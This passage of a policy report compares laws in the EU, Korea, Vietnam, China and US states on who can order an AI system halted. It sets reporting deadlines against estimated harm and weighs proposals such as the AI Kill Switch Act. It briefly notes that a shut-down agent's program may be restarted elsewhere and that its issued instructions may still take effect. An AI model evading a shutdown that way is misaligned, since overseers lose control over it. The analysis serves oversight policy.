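| Law | Who can order a halt or must carry it out | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | National authorities and the European Commission; companies using high-risk systems | Availability on the market; a company's own use of a system |
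| Korea, informatisation act | Head of any central government agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body | The running system or service |
| Korea, AI act | Science minister, after an investigation | The violation, which may mean stopping the service |
| Vietnam, AI law | Developers, providers and state agencies, after a serious incident | The system, by suspension or recall |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers; regulators if a provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious | Illegal content; then the service |
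| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers that discover a major security threat; regulators if a provider refuses to make corrections | Some functions or the whole service |
| California AI Transparency Act | Provider, within 96 hours; public lawyers can sue | A licensee's use, if it has removed the ability to label AI content |

Stopping an agent may require action in several places. If a company stops the model, instructions the model has already issued may still take effect. If the company shuts down the server running the agent's program, someone or something may restart the program elsewhere. Perez lists six places to intervene, from the model to the power supply, which different firms usually control. No law in the survey provides for halting an agent at several of them at once.

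The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure, but gives no public authority the power to use it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* has postponed this requirement and companies' duty to suspend risky systems they use. Under the amended *Article 113*, both apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

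According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the EU's AI Office has been able to run evaluations, require remedial measures and impose fines since 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Office is now the only supervisor of AI systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models. These powers could help with a persistent fault, but an evaluation is unlikely to finish within minutes.

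The US government used export controls to restrict Fable 5 because no AI law gave it the power to halt the model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but don't authorise anyone to stop a model. A California State Assembly committee noted that an early draft of SB 53 did not require developers to be able to shut a model down, unlike SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024.

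The companies' own policies have a similar gap. Perez found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have policies for delaying or withholding a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but not for halting one already in use.

### Reporting deadlines

A sudden failure does its harm long before the deadlines for reporting an incident. The table's last column shows how many sessions at the invented service would be harmed if a failure in 1% of sessions continued until each deadline.

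| Incident | Deadline | Harmed sessions by then |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York: imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 100,000 |
| EU: widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 200,000 |
| New York: other critical safety incidents | 72 hours | 300,000 |
| EU: death | 10 days | 1 million |
| EU: other serious incidents | 15 days | 1.5 million |
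| California: other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 1.5 million |

The New York deadlines come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and take effect on 1 January 2027. The California deadlines come from CounselStack's copy of the statute. The EU figures are for high-risk systems. They probably have limited effect for now, because the postponement also covers the rules that define which systems are high-risk. For general-purpose models, Perez gives a range of two to fifteen days under the AI Act and its voluntary code of practice.

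These periods start only when the developer knows about the incident or, in New York, has good reason to believe one has occurred. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July 2026, nine days after the intrusion began. A 72-hour deadline starting then would have expired on 23 July, and a 15-day deadline on 4 August. Such reports can help regulators investigate and prevent a repeat, but they come too late to limit the original harm.

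### Should governments be able to order a stop?

An outside authority has less reason to protect the developer's revenue, and it can act when the developer refuses to stop or wants to restart too soon. In 632 of the 972 unstopped incidents, Perez judged that a stop was possible but something necessary was missing. In 506 of these, legal authority was missing, though this count depends heavily on the decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem.

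For agentic systems, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases, mostly involving vehicles and robots. A government order would have achieved little in those cases without a working way to stop the system. A duty to build and maintain one is therefore at least as important as the power to order its use.

The main argument against compulsory halts is that they can hurt people who depend on the service. Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, who lost access in the June halt. Anthropic also objected that the safeguard flaw was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the halt was justified.

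A halt can hurt the person it is meant to protect. A failed California bill, the PAUSE Act, would have required a companion chatbot to stop replying after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the case. This could have prevented dangerous replies, but it might also have left a distressed person waiting without a reply.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down a system after a defined incident. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days, but would have to comply in the meantime. The bill sets no time limit on a halt and no conditions for restarting. Perez recommends that emergency orders state their reasons, expire soon unless renewed and specify what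 must happen before service resumes. Hospitals, banks and utilities would also have to be able to provide minimum service without the AI.

These safeguards would make a government power less dangerous, but it would still be slow. Even the order to withdraw Fable 5 gave Anthropic 90 minutes, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. In that time, a failure in 1% of sessions would harm about 6,250 sessions at the invented service. The operator would therefore still need its own way to stop the system within minutes.
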